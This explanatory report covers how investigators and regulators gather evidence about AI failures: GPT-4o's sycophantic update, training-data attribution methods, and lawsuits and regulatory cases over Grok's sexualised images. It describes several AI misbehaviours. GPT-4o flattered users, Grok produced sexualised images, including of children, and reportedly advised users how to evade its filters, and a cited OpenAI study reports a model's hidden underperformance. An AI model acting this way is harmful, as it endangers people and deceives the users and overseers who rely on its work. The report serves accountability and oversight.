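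Experienced staff had also talked to the model before release, a step OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some testers were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", but none of its pre-release tests measured it. Its researchers were studying related problems, including emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, although OpenAI also checked answers to high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health.

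OpenAI then had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone were enough reason to hold back the update. It released the update because the trial users had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

This admission is probably the most useful part of either post for a regulator. It establishes that OpenAI had some warning and chose to go ahead. It is less clear how much warning OpenAI had, because it wrote its account after the update had failed. "Slightly off" might summarise a passing remark or a detailed memo with examples of dangerous advice. The testers' original messages would show which it was and who read them before the release.

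| Step | What OpenAI disclosed | Records that could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | It added a signal based on thumbs ratings; the main signal lost influence | Reward weights, training configuration, change log, saved trial models |
| Offline tests | Results generally looked good; no release test tracked sycophancy | Test questions, with scores for the old and new versions |
| User trials | A small number of users seemed to like the model | Number of users, dates, results for each measure, sample conversations |
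| Expert testing | Some testers thought the model felt slightly off | Testers' original notes and messages |
| Release | Positive user signals outweighed the testers' doubts | Approval record, meeting notes, names of those who decided |
| Rollback | Prompt changes late on Sunday, then a return to the earlier version | Deployment logs, text of the prompt changes, model version for each conversation |

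Neither post includes any of the records in the last column. OpenAI did promise to explicitly approve model behaviour for each launch and to treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block it. If it keeps a written record of those approvals, a future investigator will have less to reconstruct.

The dates also matter if someone claims that a particular conversation caused harm, but the date of a conversation is not enough to identify which model produced the responses. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. A user who wrote to ChatGPT on Monday could therefore have received an answer from the new model with the changed prompt or from the older model. Some users in the A/B tests would have used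 the new model before 24 April.

### Methods for linking an output to training

The suspected cause in the GPT-4o case was a mixture of training signals. In other cases, an investigator suspects particular files and may try to find them in the developer's records or infer their influence from the model.

The easiest way to check whether a file was used in training is to look it up in the dataset's provenance records, which show where each file came from, when the developer obtained it and which training run used it. If the records include hashes, searching for a known file is quick. But a search by ordinary hash will miss copies of an image that someone has cropped or recompressed. A perceptual hash, computed from an image's appearance, can still match after small changes, but it can occasionally match an unrelated image. The developer may also have downloaded a file and filtered it out before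 training, so the investigator needs the list of files used in the run as well as the list of files collected.

Reinforcement learning creates a further gap in the records, because the model itself writes many of the answers it learns from during training. Unless the developer saved those answers and their scores, investigators may have nothing to examine. Investigators also can't rule out training data as the cause just because it passed safety screening. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that such data can still make a model misbehave.

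**Comparing checkpoints.** Developers usually save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. An investigator can run the same test on different checkpoints to find when a behaviour began. If the behaviour persists once it appears, the investigator can test the middle checkpoint first and halve the range each time, which takes about six rounds for 64 checkpoints. Common behaviours take fairly little testing to detect, but a rare one may require thousands of replies from each checkpoint. A behaviour that grows gradually has no clear starting point.

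The comparison identifies a period of training, and anything the model learned in that period could be the cause. Investigators can also subtract one checkpoint's weights from another's, but this shows only where the model changed, not what the changes do. Even with full access, investigators may not find the cause. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that the company did not find the exact cause of one model's hidden underperformance.

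**Training-data attribution.** This method estimates how an output would have differed if a given example had been absent from training. The direct approach is to retrain the model without the example, preferably several times, because training involves chance. Doing this for millions of examples is out of the question. One shortcut, the influence function, estimates the effect from a single trained model:

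influence of z on y ≈ −∇L(y)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is the training example and y is the output under investigation. L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts an item, and ∇L is its gradient, which measures how a small change in each model weight affects the loss. H describes the curvature of the training loss as the weights change together. A large negative result means counting z more heavily in training would probably have made y more likely.

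H is hard to compute because it has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with a billion weights, H has 10^18 entries, far too many to compute in full, so researchers use approximations. The formula also assumes that training has settled near a stable point and that removing one example makes only a small difference. The scores can also understate the effect of duplicates. If a dataset holds 500 near-identical copies of an image, removing one may change almost nothing, so each copy gets a low score even if together they taught the model to reproduce the image.

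An investigator and a company that use different approximations may get different rankings. This is one reason to treat the scores as indicators rather than proof of a cause, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise. Attribution would also have been of limited help with GPT-4o, because no single thumbs-up is likely to explain the flattery if the problem was the overall weight given to the ratings.

**Membership inference.** An investigator without the dataset can still try to infer from the model whether it trained on a file. Models tend to predict their training examples better than similar unseen material. The simplest test compares the model's loss on the suspect file with its loss on files that were certainly not in the training data. This takes little compute if the investigator can obtain the model's probabilities. Stronger tests train comparison models with and without the file, which takes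 much more compute.

A test's false positive rate can make a positive result nearly worthless. Suppose a test flags 20% of the files a model trained on and 1% of other files. An investigator checks a million files, 100 of which were in the training data. The test correctly flags about 20 of them and wrongly flags about 9,999 others, so only about one flagged file in 500 was in the training data.

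The same test can be useful for a single file when there is other evidence. If that evidence puts the chance that the model trained on the file at 50%, a flag raises it to about 95%. The absence of a flag lowers it only to about 45%, so a company could not rely on a negative result to clear itself. These figures assume that the error rates are correct, which is hard to ensure because the comparison files have to resemble the suspect file closely. If they are newer or come from another source, the test may detect that difference rather than whether the model trained on the file.

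### What the Grok class action would have to prove

A lawsuit over Grok shows how these methods might matter in court. On 26 August 2026, a woman suing as Jane Doe 1 filed a proposed class action in a federal court in California. Images of her abuse as a child have circulated online for nearly two decades. She alleges that Grok used those images to produce new abusive material depicting her, according to AFP's *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images* (2026). She also accuses xAI of including such material in its training data, according to the Irish Examiner's *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk's AI chatbot used photos*.

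Neither xAI nor its owner SpaceX responded to reporters' requests for comment on the suit. Elon Musk had written in January that he was aware of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok, and that Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal. He was describing Grok's outputs and did not address the allegation about training.

The evidence described so far is better suited to proving what the new images depict. The plaintiff's lawyers say the Canadian Centre for Child Protection used digital fingerprints of known abuse images to identify AI-generated material on X that depicts her. Because police and child protection organisations have catalogued the original series, her lawyers can argue that the person shown is a real and identified victim, which is difficult to establish in many cases about AI-generated images.

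The kind of fingerprint the Centre used matters. An ordinary hash of an old image cannot match a newly generated one, because the files differ. A perceptual hash might match if the new image closely resembles the old. But the images could also closely resemble each other because a user uploaded the old one and asked Grok to alter it, in which case Grok could have depicted the plaintiff without ever training on her images. The complaint itself alleges that xAI designed Grok to alter real photographs. The saved request, with any uploaded file, is the record most likely to show which explanation is correct. If the user uploaded nothing and Grok still reproduced distinctive details of a known image, training would become a much more plausible source.

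The complaint cites Grok's terms of service to support its training allegation. As CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos* describes the argument, the terms treat anything posted on X as training material, so abuse images posted there over the past year were probably used. The terms may show that xAI claimed permission to train on posts, but not that it trained on these images or that its filters failed to remove them. Recently posted images could have affected only models trained after they were posted.

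The images Grok can generate do not establish whether its training data included abuse images. The complaint says that a model able to make sexual images will inevitably produce some abuse material if users can get around its text filter with indirect wording. This may well be true, but the model might do so by combining what it learned about children from ordinary photographs with what it learned about sex from images of adults.

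To prove that training on her images led to a particular output, the plaintiff would need roughly this chain of evidence:

1. A match between a known abuse image and a file in xAI's training collection, with the date xAI obtained it.
2. A record showing that the file survived filtering and that a particular training run used it.
3. A version history connecting that run to the model that produced the output.
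4. A test, such as retraining or attribution, suggesting that the output would have been different without the file.

The last step is by far the hardest, but she may not need it for every claim. If a claim is that xAI held or used illegal images, the earlier records might be enough, whether or not the images changed Grok's answers. The number of files could also affect the damages. AFP reports that the suit relies on Masha's Law, a US statute that lets victims recover at least $150,000 per violation.

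The complaint also alleges that xAI fed Grok's own images back into training. Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images* (2026) describes the potential result as a cycle. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* reports the same claim. To support the claim, an investigator would have to find a particular Grok output among the inputs to a later training run. If xAI kept complete records of those inputs, they could also help refute it.

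Outsiders can test some models without the company's help. An earlier suit against xAI, brought by three Tennessee teenagers, now also names the image-model developer Stability AI. Lieff Cabraser, a law firm for the plaintiffs, says the amended complaint alleges that Stability AI trained its open-weight models on child abuse material. An expert could download those models, examine the weights and test whether particular images were in the training data, all without a court order. Grok's weights would probably have to come from xAI. In both cases, the training dataset would be better evidence than an inference from the model.

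Jane Doe 1 also asks the court to order xAI to destroy any illegal material it holds. Deleting those files would destroy what may be the best evidence that xAI had them, and it would not alter the weights of a model already trained on them. Before any deletion, a body with legal authority to handle the images could record their hashes, and the court could require xAI to preserve the lists showing which training runs used them.

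## Grok's sexualised images: how regulators gathered evidence about safeguards

At the end of 2025, X gave its users a one-click way to edit photographs posted there. Many asked the chatbot Grok to undress women and children, and Grok posted the results in public. Jane Doe 1's lawsuit is one of many legal responses. The dispute since then has been over whether xAI removed its safeguards, never built any, or built ones that users got around. The European Commission and Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, can both compel X to answer questions about this, unlike the members of Congress who wrote to xAI about Grok's antisemitic posts. Neither regulator had announced a decision by 5 December 2026.

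### From the edit button to the state lawsuits

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 August 2025 | xAI launches Grok Imagine, an image generator with a "spicy" mode for sexual content |
| 29 December | Use of Grok's image feature surges, shortly after Elon Musk announces one-click editing |
| 31 December | Musk shares a Grok image of himself in a bikini |
| 5 January 2026 | Ofcom asks X for an explanation |
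| 8 January | The Commission orders X to retain its Grok records; X limits image creation to paying users |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 14 January | X adds technical restrictions on undressing people |
| 26 January | The Commission opens formal proceedings |
| 3 February | Ofcom explains that it cannot investigate image creation by the standalone Grok service; the UK's data protection regulator opens its own case; French police search X's Paris office |
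| February and March | Ofcom tests X and Grok with its own accounts |
| 24 March | The city of Baltimore sues |
| 14 October | Ofcom narrows its investigation |
| 23 November | Virginia and Oregon sue |

*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times article, describes how X introduced restrictions in two steps. X first limited the image feature to paying users, which sharply reduced the number of images. It then announced that its Grok account would refuse all requests to show real people in bikinis or similarly revealing clothes. The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

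The company has mostly held users responsible. In early January X's safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it (quoted in part in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). Later that month X declared "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. Masnick and Bode report in *grok*, a page of posts from the blog Techdirt, that xAI sued a user in July over abuse images made with Grok. They add that police have arrested several people for using Grok this way, in some cases because X had reported them.

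### What the estimate of three million measures

The most widely quoted estimate is that Grok's image feature produced about 3 million sexualised images, about 23,000 of them of children, in 11 days. It comes from *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online hate and disinformation. The Center took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images the feature produced from 29 December to 8 January inclusive. The Record's account of the state lawsuits gives the period as eight days. An AI tool classed 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as photorealistic sexualised images of people. Researchers used a second AI-assisted process to look for sexualised images of children, checked by hand that the person was clearly under 18, and counted 101. The Center then scaled these counts up to all 4.6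 million images.

The sampling margin for the 65% share is 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 20,000), or about 0.7 percentage points, which is roughly 30,000 images either way at 95% confidence. The estimate for children is based on far fewer images, so its range is proportionately much wider, from about 19,000 to 28,000.

The AI tool's mistakes could affect the estimate more than sampling error. The Center reports an F1 score of 95% for the tool, which combines precision (the share of flagged images that really were sexualised) with recall (the share of sexualised images that the tool flagged). The true total would be about 2.7 million if all the mistakes were false alarms, and about 3.3 million if they were all sexualised images that the tool missed.

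The definition of a sexualised image probably matters most. The Center counted as sexualised any photorealistic image of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. It did not examine the prompts or the original photographs, and it acknowledges that it therefore cannot tell how many people had consented or how many originals were already sexualised. Three million is a reasonable estimate of the number of sexualised images Grok published, but a regulator would have to do more work to establish how many were illegal.

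For a narrower count, Conger and colleagues used two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to detect women and the other to classify images as sexual or not, and then reviewed a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% (1.8 million) of the 4.4 million images Grok posted from 31 December to 8 January were sexualised images of women.

The two totals can also help to date the surge. By the Times's count, Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December. If the Center's 4.6 million and the Times's 4.4 million are comparable, Grok produced very roughly 100,000 images a day on 29 and 30 December, against perhaps 15,000 a day in the week before and almost 500,000 a day afterwards. Use therefore seems to have jumped twice, first with the edit button and then with Musk's bikini post. City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026) instead alleges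 that non-consensual images "exploded" with the release of Grok 4.1 on about 17 November. These figures don't support that date. But they include harmless images, so the November totals could hide a smaller rise in sexualised ones, a question X's own logs would settle.

Both estimates are based on images that Grok published on X, so they exclude refused requests and anything from the private app. Outsiders can't easily get this missing data. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research on the subject by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch. Musk had also sued the Center in 2023 over its collection of data from X. A court dismissed that case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026.

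Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports the Center's finding that 29% of the sampled images of children were still accessible on X on 15 January, and that some images remained available at their direct web addresses after X had removed the posts. A moderation log that recorded only the deletion of posts would make X's clean-up look more complete than it was.

### The Commission's retention order and the missing risk report

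Ten days after the surge began, the Commission ordered X to keep all internal documents and data relating to Grok until the end of 2026. The Commission had not yet opened an investigation, and The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok* (2026) describes the order as preventive, in case the Commission needed the documents later. In their ordinary sense, the words "all internal documents and data" cover classifier configurations, test results and launch approvals as well as emails. The order could not recover data X had already deleted, so any log that X kept for less than ten days may have lost its entries for the start of the surge.

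The Commission has to use other powers in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to obtain the records. It can request information under Article 67, and it can order access to a platform's databases and algorithms, with explanations, under Article 72. A company that gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer risks a fine of up to 1% of its worldwide annual turnover. A company that ignores a request risks the same fine only if the Commission made the request by formal decision. The Commission can then add periodic payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company answers.

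On 26 January the European Commission opened formal proceedings. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, and whether X sent the Commission a special risk assessment before deploying functions that critically affect the platform's risks (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

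The second of these is much easier to prove. The Commission needs to establish that the law required a report, and then find out whether X wrote one and when. It does not need to reconstruct how a filter behaved on New Year's Eve. The legal requirement may be harder to establish than the facts about the report, because X could argue that Grok is a separate service. Vergnolle, who studied the corporate and technical links between X and Grok, concludes that Grok is either part of X's own service or a related system, and that X should have assessed it in either case. The Commission has not yet ruled on this.

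X's annual risk reports are useful evidence. Vergnolle found that none of the three published so far mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. In one of them, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread a "low risk item", saying that its controls were managing it. An investigator would ask for the test results and block rates behind that rating, and for the name of the person who approved it. If X rated the risk before it added image editing, the rating may have been defensible at the time but out of date by December.

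The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, uses such reports as evidence in a case about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The Commission points out that Meta's first four annual reports identified the risk, which remained largely unchanged over that period. The reports therefore help to prove that Meta knew about the risk. X's silence about Grok would instead support a charge that X never looked for its risks. Meta can now inspect the file and reply before any final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

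The Meta proceedings took about two years and eight months to reach this stage. At the same pace, preliminary findings on Grok would come in the autumn of 2028, long after the retention order runs out on 31 December 2026. The Commission had not publicly extended the order by 5 December. Anything it has already obtained is safe, and X has lawsuits to defend in the United States, which would normally oblige it to keep relevant evidence. But the Commission would be relying on another country's courts for records that it may not yet know it needs, and extending the order would cost it very little. (In the same week an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. It came too late to govern what X did in December 2025.)

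### Ofcom's information requests and its own tests

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, opened an investigation a week later, and sent the first legally binding information requests the week after that. Ofcom (2026) said companies must answer such requests accurately, completely and on time, or expect a fine. It has not disclosed its questions because the law restricts what it can publish during an investigation.

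The case falls under the Online Safety Act 2023. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the Act requires X to assess the risk of illegal content on its service, take proportionate measures to prevent people from encountering it, and remove it swiftly once aware of it. Section 9 also requires a new assessment before any significant change to the service. Ofcom, like the Commission, can therefore start by looking for a risk assessment dated before 29 December.

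The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but Ofcom can fine a company far less for ignoring an information request. In September 2026 it fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and another £30,000 for failing to respond to an information request (Ofcom, 2026). If X expected a fine of about £30,000, it might well pay rather than hand over damaging test results. The threat of a fine would put pressure on X only if X believed that Ofcom would go much closer to the maximum.

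Ofcom also gathered evidence without X's help. Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2023), which it updates as it plans new research, announced that its staff would use X, and Grok on X, through accounts and devices Ofcom manages, and record what they saw. Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks technology regulation, calls this a behavioural audit and dates the announcement to 17 February. Because Ofcom controls the accounts and devices, it can document each input, output and time itself, and X cannot edit that part of the record.

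The timing limits what the audit can prove. By February X had put the feature behind a paywall and restricted the editing of real people, so Ofcom was testing a system that X had already changed. The results could help show whether X was still failing in its duties. To establish what happened in December, Ofcom has to rely on X's records and on material that other people saved at the time.

The law also complicates such tests. On 6 February it became a crime in the UK to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one. Testers can use photographs of consenting adults, but it is legally much harder to test whether a system will sexualise children, which is the failure a regulator would most want to measure. The company's block records are a partial substitute, because they show how the filter handled real requests without anyone making new ones.

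On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and related duties on reporting and complaints. It had found that, under specific conditions, accounts that had not verified their age could reach pornography behind X's age gate. This was not directly connected to the reports about Grok, and X changed the system as soon as Ofcom raised the problem. Ofcom then set aside the duties to protect children from harmful content so that it could finish the rest sooner. It made no findings on those duties, so X has not been cleared, and Ofcom may return to them. Child sexual abuse material remains in the case because it is illegal content. Ofcom promised another update before the end of 2026.

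### Why Ofcom could not investigate the standalone Grok service

The Online Safety Act covers services where users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. A chatbot that talks to one person at a time may fit none of these. Even when the Act covers a chatbot, it generally doesn't cover images the chatbot creates without searching the internet, unless other users can see them or they are pornographic. If they are pornographic, the provider's duty is to use age checks to keep children from seeing them.

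The law can treat two identical images differently depending on whether they are shared. If a user asks Grok on X to undress a colleague and Grok posts the result in the thread, other people can encounter it, so X's duties apply. If the same user makes the image in the Grok app and saves it to a phone, nobody has shared it through a regulated service. Ofcom therefore said that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone service, but it continued to demand answers from xAI and was considering a case about age checks.

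The worst material may have come from Grok's standalone app and website rather than from X. The City of Baltimore cites a WIRED investigation that found images from the app and website "vastly more explicit" than those on X. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026) reports that its researchers saw dark web users share topless images of young girls and say they had made them with Grok. The users' claim is weak evidence of where the images came from, since they may be mistaken or boasting. An inference log, a watermark or signed metadata could confirm it, but Ofcom has no case about standalone Grok in which to demand them.

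The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, may be able to close some of the gap. Its investigation covers X and xAI, and includes both the development and deployment of Grok. The regulator is examining whether the companies used personal data lawfully and built in safeguards against harmful manipulated images. A photograph of an identifiable person is personal data whether or not the user shares the edited version.

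### What the American states allege

In January, 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI. They argued that xAI had designed some of this behaviour, including the spicy mode, as "a feature, not a bug", according to Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*. *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*, from the Office of the Attorney General for the District of Columbia, reports that they wanted xAI to eliminate the images Grok had already produced, act against users who had made illegal ones, and let everyone on X control whether Grok could edit their content. Here too, deleting the images without saving copies would destroy evidence against those users.

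Baltimore sued X, xAI and SpaceX two months later under its consumer protection ordinance. The city alleges that the companies promoted Grok as a safe general-purpose assistant while selling a tool that undressed people with minimal prompting. It also alleges that Grok creates the images and does more than transmit users' material. This matters because American law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that SpaceX and xAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

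*Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two states' suits of 23 November are the first by states against SpaceX over Grok. *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes* (Chen, 2026) reports that they also rely on consumer protection law. Virginia alleges that Musk led a decision to win users with sexual content, and that the companies "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to do it. Both states allege that the companies falsely claimed to have strong safeguards. They want injunctions, civil penalties, legal costs and the return of illegal profits. A spokesperson for SpaceX and X did not immediately respond to The Record.

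The claim about false statements may be easier to prove, since the states would not have to show why Grok produced any particular image. They would need the statement, its date, and evidence that it was untrue or misleading at the time. Whether they could prove this would depend partly on the wording. "Zero tolerance" describes a policy, and X could say that it punished offenders whenever it found them. The states say X also gave an assurance that it had deployed tools to stop Grok from generating these images. An expert can check that factual claim against the classifier configuration on the day X made it.

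Outside tests after January also bear on this claim. *X’s Grok chatbot is still generating fake nude images* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported in June on research in which users could still obtain deepfake nudes. In September, *X continues to host CSAM content* (Hutchinson, 2026) described similar findings by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. The states add that Grok "even advises users how to circumvent" its own moderation. A chatbot's description of its filters may be wrong, but a tester can test the advice by following it. This evidence doesn't show what xAI knew in December 2025. If their cases reach discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must produce relevant documents, the states can pursue that question.

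### Removed, missing or evaded

Virginia's phrase "stripped out" could mean that xAI switched off filters it once had, or that it launched without filters its competitors use. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) summarises the allegation as avoiding safeguards at design and launch, which sounds more like the second meaning. X's statements imply that the filters were adequate but users misused the tool anyway. Investigators can use the same records to distinguish between all three accounts.

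| Record | xAI removed the safeguard | The safeguard never covered these images | Users evaded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier configuration, August 2025 to January 2026 | A category disappears, a threshold rises, or an action changes from "block" to "flag" | No category for revealing edits of real people until January | The category and threshold stay the same throughout |
| Block rate on a fixed set of saved requests | Falls on the date of the change | Low from the start | High for plain wording, low for disguised wording |
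| Users' request histories | Plain requests that used to fail now succeed | Plain requests succeed at the first attempt | Success tends to follow refusals and rewording |
| Test results before launch | Good results under the old settings; no retest after the change | No test of edits to real people's photographs, or bad results and a launch anyway | Good results on plain requests; testers missed the tricks |
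| Risk assessments | Rely on a filter that xAI later weakened | Do not mention image editing | Discuss evasion and list measures against it |

The number of images Grok produced is a poor guide to which account is right, because it rises if either demand grows or the filters weaken. The total rose about fourteenfold between the nine days before 31 December and the nine days from that date. If the number of requests had stayed the same, Grok would have to have been blocking at least 93% of them beforehand, which is hard to believe. Most of the increase would almost certainly have happened even with unchanged filters, because demand grew.

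Block rates can also mislead. If a user asks for the same image 20 times in slightly different words and succeeds only on the last attempt, the filter has blocked 95% of the requests, but the user still has the image. A company defending its filter would quote the 95%. An investigator should also find out what share of the users who sought a prohibited image eventually got one, and what share of the people they targeted were depicted in one. Both figures require logs that link repeated attempts by the same account.

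If the moderation log contains scores, investigators can test the effect of a weakened threshold without generating new images, which can take much less work than replaying requests to a chatbot. In a hypothetical case where the threshold rose from 0.6 in November to 0.8 in January, they could check 1,000 January requests that the filter let through. If 700 scored above 0.6, the old threshold would have blocked them. If only 30 did, the change in threshold explains very little. The method fails if xAI also replaced the classifier between the two dates, or if the classifier had no category for the conduct, because there would be no comparable score. An image editor can also have separate filters for the prompt, the uploaded photograph and the finished picture, so investigators need the settings for each.

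The public evidence mainly suggests that Grok's safeguards never covered the bikini images. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that Grok typically refused to generate nude images but complied with requests to put the people in photographs into revealing clothes. xAI seems to have chosen that limit, and users could get the bikini images without any trick. After X's January restrictions, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis, though Conger and colleagues found that it still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. X was evidently able to block most bikini requests within about two weeks of the surge. An earlier version of the filter might have covered these images before someone relaxed it, and only the configuration history can rule that out.

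Evasion more plausibly explains some of the nude images, and perhaps some of the images of children. An investigator should therefore ask for separate block rates for revealing clothing, nudity and apparent minors, on both X and the standalone app. With a single overall rate, good performance in one category could hide a failure in another.

Dates help show what the company knew. According to the City of Baltimore, Musk replied "Perfect" to Grok's picture of him in a bikini. This shows that he knew Grok would make such images of a man who had asked for one, but not that he knew about the images of children. The Guardian was reporting by 2 January that Grok had generated images of minors in minimal clothing, but X did not restrict the editing of images of real people until 14 January. Its first response, the paywall, reduced the number of people who could make the images but did not filter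 what they made. Messages and approvals from those 12 days would show what staff proposed, who chose the paywall, and whether anyone had warned that it would not be enough. Vergnolle cites internal documents that put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025, so there may have been few people to give such a warning.

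## The French investigation of X: evidence held in another country

Paris prosecutors can put more personal pressure on X's managers than the Commission or Ofcom can. They can search offices, summon executives for questioning and ask judges to issue warrants. But X and xAI are American companies, and the prompts, weights and logs needed to explain Grok's behaviour are probably on servers outside France. X refused to hand over its recommendation algorithm in July 2025, and the US Justice Department reportedly refused to help in April 2026.

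### How a complaint about an algorithm became a case about Grok

On 12 January 2025 the cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office received two reports, one from Éric Bothorel, a member of parliament, and one from a senior public official. Both concerned the suspected use of X's recommendation algorithm, the software that chooses which posts people see, for foreign interference. *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* reports that the official complained that a "major modification" to the algorithm had increased hateful content (Hendrix (2026)). In July the prosecutor's office announced that it had brought in the gendarmerie, one of France's national police forces, and that it suspected an organised group of tampering with an automated data system and fraudulently extracting data from it (Parquet de Paris (2025)).

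Prosecutors sent X a request on 19 July. X announced that it had refused access to its "recommendation algorithm and real-time data" and said it had a legal right to refuse. According to ThePrint's *X says it won't cooperate with 'politically motivated' French probe*, prosecutors replied that they had asked only for the algorithm and had offered a secure channel for sending it. FBC News' *Paris prosecutors* (2025) reports that they also said they had not sought private data. The text of the request would show whether they asked for real-time data. This matters legally because real-time data would include what users write, whereas the algorithm is the company's own file.

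Even if X had complied, the July version of the algorithm might have been of limited use. The official had complained about a change made by January, so investigators also needed the earlier versions and the edit history.

The investigation expanded to include Grok in November 2025. The chatbot had written in a French post that the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau were designed for disinfection against typhus, a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. Grok later posted that this was wrong. A human rights group filed a complaint over the post, according to LDH's *Perquisition dans les locaux de X* (2026). Prosecutors added allegations of Holocaust denial and of complicity in possessing and distributing child abuse images, and in January they added sexual deepfakes.

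Reuters' *Why French prosecutors are investigating Elon Musk’s X* (2026) describes some of the prosecutors' evidence. In 2025 X replaced a child-protection tool called SAFER with its own system. Between June and October, the number of France-related reports X sent to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children fell by 81.4%. Prosecutors could learn this without X's cooperation, because the Center is the American clearing house for child sexual abuse material and receives the reports.

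A fall this large justifies investigating the new system, but it could have other causes. Users may have posted less of the material, or X may have changed how it assigns reports to countries. Comparing X's reports for other countries over the same months would help, since a worse detection tool should reduce those too. The best test would be to run both tools on the same known files, but investigators would need the new system and its settings, which X holds.

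Gendarmes searched X's French offices on 3 February 2026, with Europol, the EU's police agency, present. Parquet de Paris (2026) also announced that it had summoned Elon Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's chief executive until July 2025, to voluntary interviews on 20 April. It had summoned X employees to testify as witnesses that week. A person who attends a voluntary interview is not under arrest and may leave or stay silent. Musk did not attend, and prosecutors noted "the absence of those summoned" (Turki, 2026, *Elon Musk skips probe as France investigates X*). Yaccarino did not attend either.

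On 6 May prosecutors passed the case to investigating judges, who direct the more serious or complex criminal inquiries in France. The prosecutors asked the judges to place three companies (X Corp, X AI and X.AI Holdings Corp), Musk and Yaccarino under formal investigation, a step that precedes any decision to hold a trial. If the suspects ignore a summons, the judges can issue a warrant that places them under formal investigation (Parquet de Paris (2026)). The suspected offences now include collecting personal data unlawfully, failing to keep it secure and violating the secrecy of correspondence.

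A child-protection association joined the case as a civil party in June, according to e-Enfance's *Pédocriminalité en ligne, contenus sexuels générés par IA* (2026). This status lets it ask the judges to order specific investigative steps. Noude (2026) reports in *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* that at the end of August Brousse, who heads the cybercrime section, was still calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation, in a book due out the following week. Musk and X deny wrongdoing and call the investigation political.

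### Did the United States refuse to help?

The reports of an American refusal all rely on the Wall Street Journal, which saw a two-page letter from the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs, the office that handles foreign requests for evidence. Reuters gives the date as a Friday, which would be 17 April, while Brussels Signal's *US Justice Department refuses to help French counterpart investigating X* (2026) gives 18 April.

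Paris prosecutors said they had no knowledge of the letter, according to CP24's *Paris prosecutors reject accusation in rift with Musk over X probe* (2026). This doesn't contradict the Journal, because the Americans reportedly wrote to France's justice ministry, and prosecutors may not have received a copy. An xAI official also publicly thanked the Justice Department for its decision, so the refusal is very probably real.

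What the Americans refused is less clear. Brussels Signal reports that they rejected several requests, including efforts to compel interviews with Musk and other executives, but the xAI official mentioned only interviews. None of the coverage mentions a French request for Grok's prompts, logs or weights, so the United States may not yet have ruled on those.

In the letter, US officials objected on free speech grounds, accusing France of "wrongfully regulating through prosecution the business activities of a social media platform". This objection is strongest for Holocaust denial and the recommendation algorithm, because the US constitution protects most speech of both kinds. It is much weaker for child abuse images, which are illegal in both countries. Publishing sexual deepfakes of people without their consent has also been a US federal crime since 2025. The French judges could send a new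 request limited to these two subjects. US officials might still refuse, since they called the whole case "politically charged", but they would find a refusal harder to defend on free speech grounds.

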